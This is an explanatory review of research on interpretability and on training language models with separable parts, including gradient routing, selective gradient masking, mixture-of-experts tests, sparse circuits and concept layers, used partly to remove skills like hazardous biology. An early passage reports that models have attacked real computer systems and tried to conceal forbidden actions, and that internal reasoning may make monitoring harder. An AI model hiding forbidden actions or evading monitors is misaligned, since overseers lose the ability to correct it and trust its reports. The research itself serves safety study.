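Technical disappointments contributed to the loss of confidence in a complete account. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that extracted features from the same model got different results, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. For example, a feature labeled "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text. Lie detectors based on such features generally did no better than simpler methods.

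Lindsey also gives reasons based more on urgency. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but this may work less well as models do more of their reasoning internally. Lindsey cites the improvement in Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led a particular model to act as it did.

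The change of priorities is therefore weak evidence about whether networks contain modules. A team could believe they do and still decide that cataloguing them all would take too long. Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues published their more hopeful findings about neurons only weeks before Lindsey's announcement.

The choice between building modules in and finding those that form depends partly on how complete an account the task requires. An investigator can explain one attack with a partial account, provided it covers the mechanisms the model used. A monitor can be useful if it detects most signs of deception, even if nobody knows how the model represents the rest. But to certify that a model has lost a skill, researchers must rule out copies they haven't found. Without a complete account, they can do this only indirectly, for instance by trying to bring the skill back. The case for building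 modules in is strongest here, if training can keep the skill from forming outside its module.

Lindsey reports that, for monitoring, translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is proving easier than fully explaining its mechanisms. Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor its deployed models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

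## Training networks to have separate parts

Researchers have tried to give networks separate parts by controlling which texts can change which weights, sending different kinds of text to different experts, removing most of a network's connections, and making a network base its predictions on named concepts.

### Controlling what each text can change

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer restrict this. In its simplest form, the training step becomes

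w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w,

where the mask m is 1 if the current text may change the weight w and 0 if it may not. Cloud and colleagues place the mask slightly earlier, on the error signal that flows back through selected neurons. This stops the weights that lead into those neurons from learning, though the weights that lead out of them can still change. The whole network still takes part in every prediction.

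The first test used a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. Masks let digits 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the other 16. A separate decoder that received just the second half could redraw 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Without masks, a network trained on one set of digits can redraw the other set well, so the digits would normally share features, and the masks separated them by preventing this.

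The main test on language used a transformer with 28 million parameters and simple children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. The aim was a network that could predict the other stories but not these:

1. The researchers added extra neurons to some layers.
2. During training, on selected words in the forest stories, they slowed or reversed learning in the original neurons of those layers, which left the extra neurons to do most of the learning.
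3. They deleted the extra neurons and briefly retrained the network on the other stories.

If developers can label every forest story, they can filter those stories out of the training data, and this was the most robust option when the network was later trained on a few forest stories. But when some forest stories had no label, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption. Training on labeled stories builds forest features in the extra neurons. These neurons also become active on unlabeled forest stories and reduce the error there, so the original neurons have little left to learn. Gibson and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why the first useful circuit in their networks prevented a second one from forming.

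Absorption also extends to related words. In a larger model, the researchers confined learning about the word "California" to one number in the residual stream. The output words most closely aligned with that number later included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

An older design with separate experts lacked this advantage. It gave forest stories their own MLP blocks and used only one expert per layer for each prediction, so the expert for other stories had to learn from the unlabeled forest stories by itself. Unless every forest story was labeled, removing the forest expert made the network better at forest stories.

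### What deletion damaged

Cloud and colleagues also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. They deleted these neurons, repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, and then trained it for 20 steps on two texts from a collection related to hazardous biology. The table shows the model's prediction error (higher is worse).

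| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| General web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

The deletion raised the error on general text by 1.94 and on biology by only 1.69, so the deleted neurons also mattered a great deal for text outside biology. The effect became selective only after the repair, which restored general text almost completely but left biology 0.18 worse. The remaining damage was nearly as large when the researchers left out the 20 routed words, so the model had lost more than those words. In the experiment with stories, the network also got worse at the material it was meant to keep, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed.

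### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a successor through Anthropic's fellows program. Before training, they reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the material they want to remove. They then treat texts in three ways:

- A text known to contain the target material can change only the reserved weights.
- A text known not to contain it runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
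- A text with an uncertain label runs through the whole network and can change any weight.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. Unlike the earlier method, the new one prepares the network for this deletion, through its rule for texts without the target material. It also masks the weights themselves, so the target texts can't change the weights that lead out of the ordinary neurons.

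In the first experiment, a model with 64 million parameters learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. To test the effect of labeling errors, they hid the labels of some Spanish stories and measured

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabeled Spanish tokens.

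With 20 percent of the Spanish stories unlabeled, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.007. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabeled. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but these models are far too small to show what happens in a commercial model.

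The researchers also found direct signs of absorption. They ran stories through the trained model without any masks and measured how strongly each story would change the weights. Spanish stories would mainly change the reserved weights, and English stories would mainly change the others.

The second experiment used real labels with their natural errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, reserving one attention head and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons per layer for biology. They compared this masked model with models trained without the biology articles, and with models trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than either. A medical article can teach some biology, and the masked model seems to have kept much of the medicine while learning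 less of the biology.

To check that the knowledge was gone and not just hidden, the researchers retrained each model on a mixture that included biology until it matched an ordinary model. The masked model needed 350 steps, as many as the model trained with the stricter filter. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone a standard unlearning method needed only 50. A weaker model might relearn more slowly for unrelated reasons, so they also retrained filtered models whose original training they had stopped early, when general performance matched the masked model's. In the later stages of retraining, the masked model relearned biology about as fast as the early-stopped model whose filter had removed only the biology articles.

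The drop in performance on Wikipedia was equivalent to using about 5 or 6 percent less training compute. The drop was larger in the bilingual experiment, where the masked model ended up about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data was after 80 percent of its training. All the results are based on prediction error in small models, and they concern only a language and a body of knowledge. A user could still supply the missing biology in a prompt.

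### Experts that form for efficiency

Many large models already have parts that the network switches on and off. In a mixture of experts, each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Developers use this design because it reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Cohere's open model Command A+ has 218 billion parameters but uses only 25 billion for each token. Because the design aims for efficient prediction, an expert need not match a skill that a person would recognize.

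Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether Command A+ has such experts anyway. For each of six kinds of text, they selected the 16 of 128 experts that the router favored most compared with other kinds. They fixed these groups in advance, then prevented the router from choosing any expert in a group. A group counted as a module if removing it damaged its own kind of text more than removing 16 random experts did, and damaged no other kind tested more than a third as much as its own. They compared languages only with other languages, and other skills only with each other.

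| Group | Rise in error on its own text | Rise needed to beat random experts | Worst rise elsewhere | Limit (one third of the first column) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | 0.12 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.16 |
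| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | 0.03 |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass on the point estimates, but only Arabic passes once we allow for statistical uncertainty. Removing the Arabic experts raised the model's perplexity on Arabic, the effective number of equally likely choices for the next token, from about 8 to 49.

The result for mathematics also depends on the measure. The table shows how well the model predicts a given solution. When the model had to solve problems itself, removing the mathematics experts lowered its score on a mathematics test by 16 points and on a general reasoning test by 11. These tests had only 25 and 80 questions, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that the mathematics experts also help with other reasoning. By contrast, removing the code experts made the model worse at predicting code but didn't change its score on 60 programming problems.

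Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates easily because it has its own script and vocabulary, while mathematics, code and general reasoning share computations. But Chinese also has its own script, and its experts clearly failed the test. The method may also miss experts that matter, because it selects groups based on the router's preferences. The same selection method did find clearly separate language and task experts in another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the weak separation in Command A+ may not hold for every mixture-of-experts model.

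### Experts with assigned subjects

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) assigns each expert a role in advance. Its design, MiCRo, has four experts in every layer, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, modeled on four networks in the human brain. Han and colleagues found a partly similar division in ordinary models, but with MiCRo the developer knows from the start where each part is.

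The researchers start with a pretrained model and make four copies of every layer, including its attention heads. A router sends each token to one copy. They then train the model in three stages:

1. They train the experts on 3,055 worked answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labels each sentence with one of the four subjects, and the tokens in that sentence go to the matching expert.
2. They freeze the experts and train the router on the same answers.
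3. They train the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, without labels.

The division largely survived the third stage, although nothing in that stage enforced it. On 1,000 short sentences, the router's preference for the social expert correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much each sentence concerned mental states.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested whether the experts' labels were accurate by removing one expert at a time in five models with up to 3 billion parameters. In the Llama versions, removing the logic expert substantially reduced accuracy on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Results were less clear on two broader collections of tasks, where, for example, removing the world expert in one version also hurt performance on social tasks. Removing the language expert lowered performance on every test,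 often to the level of guessing, though the drop was smaller on one mathematics test that consists largely of formulas.

They also applied neuroscience tests that some of them had previously used to look for language and reasoning units in ordinary models. The test for demanding reasoning mostly picked out the logic expert. The language test picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The test for social reasoning worked less well.

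Despite this separation, MiCRo was at least as accurate as both an ordinary model trained on the same data and a model with four experts but no assigned subjects. It has to store four copies of each layer, though each token passes through only one.

The experts are broader than the skills in question, however. In the first stage, the logic expert's examples included 627 mathematics problems, 200 logic problems and 200 physics problems. The labels also apply to whole sentences, so every expert has to use grammar. For example, when the logic expert learns to write "She has 12 apples left", it has to make the verb agree with its subject. Every expert also begins as a copy of a model that can already use grammar and do some arithmetic. The training therefore gives each expert a subject to specialize in, but it doesn't ensure that the other three lose the skills involved.

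### Networks with few connections

A network may also separate its skills if it has too few connections to mix them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

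The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could do it with all other units fixed at their average values. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

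The circuit for quotation marks needs only 12 units and nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

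A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and another compares the average with a threshold. In a text of 20 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 1/20 = 0.05 and two give 2/20 = 0.10, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. But in a text of 40 tokens, two open brackets also give 0.05, so the circuit would close only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit, and the complete model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The correct prediction is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit. The failure also shows that a clean circuit can implement a poor rule.

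Other circuits were less clean, especially for harder tasks. Some concepts were still spread over several units that also did other work, though much less than in ordinary models. The units in the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

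Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A similar change to a signal for colons had a weaker effect. The researchers describe these results as preliminary, but the approach could help people study particular behaviors in a large model without replacing it.

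### Predictions through named concepts

The company Guide Labs takes another approach with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Guide Labs itself reports the model's performance, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

Just before the output, a concept layer divides the model's internal state into a part for known concepts, a part for concepts that have no names in advance, and a remainder. The score for each possible output token y is then an exact sum:

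score(y) = known concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

Suppose the word "sonata" has a score of 4.5, with 3 from the concept of classical music, 1 from the unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Setting the classical music contribution to zero lowers the score to 1.5. A person can see how much this concept added and can strengthen or suppress it without retraining.

To get the known concepts, Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then trained a labeling model and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens. The concept layer contains 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters. Guide Labs reports that the layer's effect on performance did not increase as models grew, and that more of the larger models' predictions went through the concepts. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of open models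 of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

Those models differ from Steerling-8B in more than the concept layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the layer's effect. The exact sum also covers only the last step, because an ordinary stack of transformer layers still produces the internal state that the concept layer divides. If the prompt is 36 + 59, a concept such as "arithmetic" might contribute to the answer, but the earlier layers would already have done most of the addition. Suppressing the concept could therefore hide the result without removing the computation that produced it, and the result could still reach the output through the unnamed concepts or the remainder.

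### How the methods compare

| Method | What it separates | Who chooses the division | Largest model | Cost | Test of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Topics, such as virology | Developers, by choosing words or texts | 0.7 billion parameters | Worse performance on other text | Deletion, which also damaged general text until repair |
| Selective gradient masking | A language or a field of knowledge | Developers, by labeling texts | 254 million | About 5–6% of compute on Wikipedia | Deletion, followed by attempts to relearn |
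| MiCRo | Four broad cognitive domains | Researchers, with a model labeling sentences | 3 billion | No loss of accuracy; four copies of each layer | Removal of whole experts |
| Weight-sparse training | Small circuits for simple tasks | Training; researchers find the circuits | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute | Removal of circuits, and of everything outside them |
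| Concept layer | Contributions to the output | Developers, through a library of concepts; training adds unnamed ones | 8 billion | Scores within about 10% of models trained on more compute (developer's report) | Changing the strength of concepts |

None of these methods has isolated grammar or arithmetic on its own. Removing Spanish removes vocabulary along with grammar, and the model may keep any grammatical machinery the two languages share in its English weights, because it can use those weights to process Spanish stories even though training on the stories doesn't change them. MiCRo's language expert handles more than grammar, and its logic expert handles more than addition. The sparse circuits for quotation marks and brackets come closest, but each handles only one narrow rule of Python's grammar in a small model.

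Skills also leak between the parts to different degrees. Selective gradient masking has the lowest measured leakage, 0.5 to 2 percent. That figure covers only how much Spanish reached the ordinary weights, not how much other work the reserved weights did. In MiCRo, removing experts showed that some tasks need several of them. A concept layer has extra channels for information its named concepts leave out, which limits how much control the named concepts provide.

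Selective gradient masking is the most promising of these methods for removing arithmetic, but the result would depend on how developers label the texts that contain it. If they marked school sums for removal and bank statements as safe, the network would process the bank statements with the reserved weights switched off, so it would have to learn a second adder in the remaining weights. If they left the bank statements unlabeled, absorption might lead the network to use the reserved adder for both kinds of text, and deleting that adder would then remove addition from both. But the developers would have to recognize every text that involves a hidden sum, including citations and questions about dates, and avoid marking it as safe.
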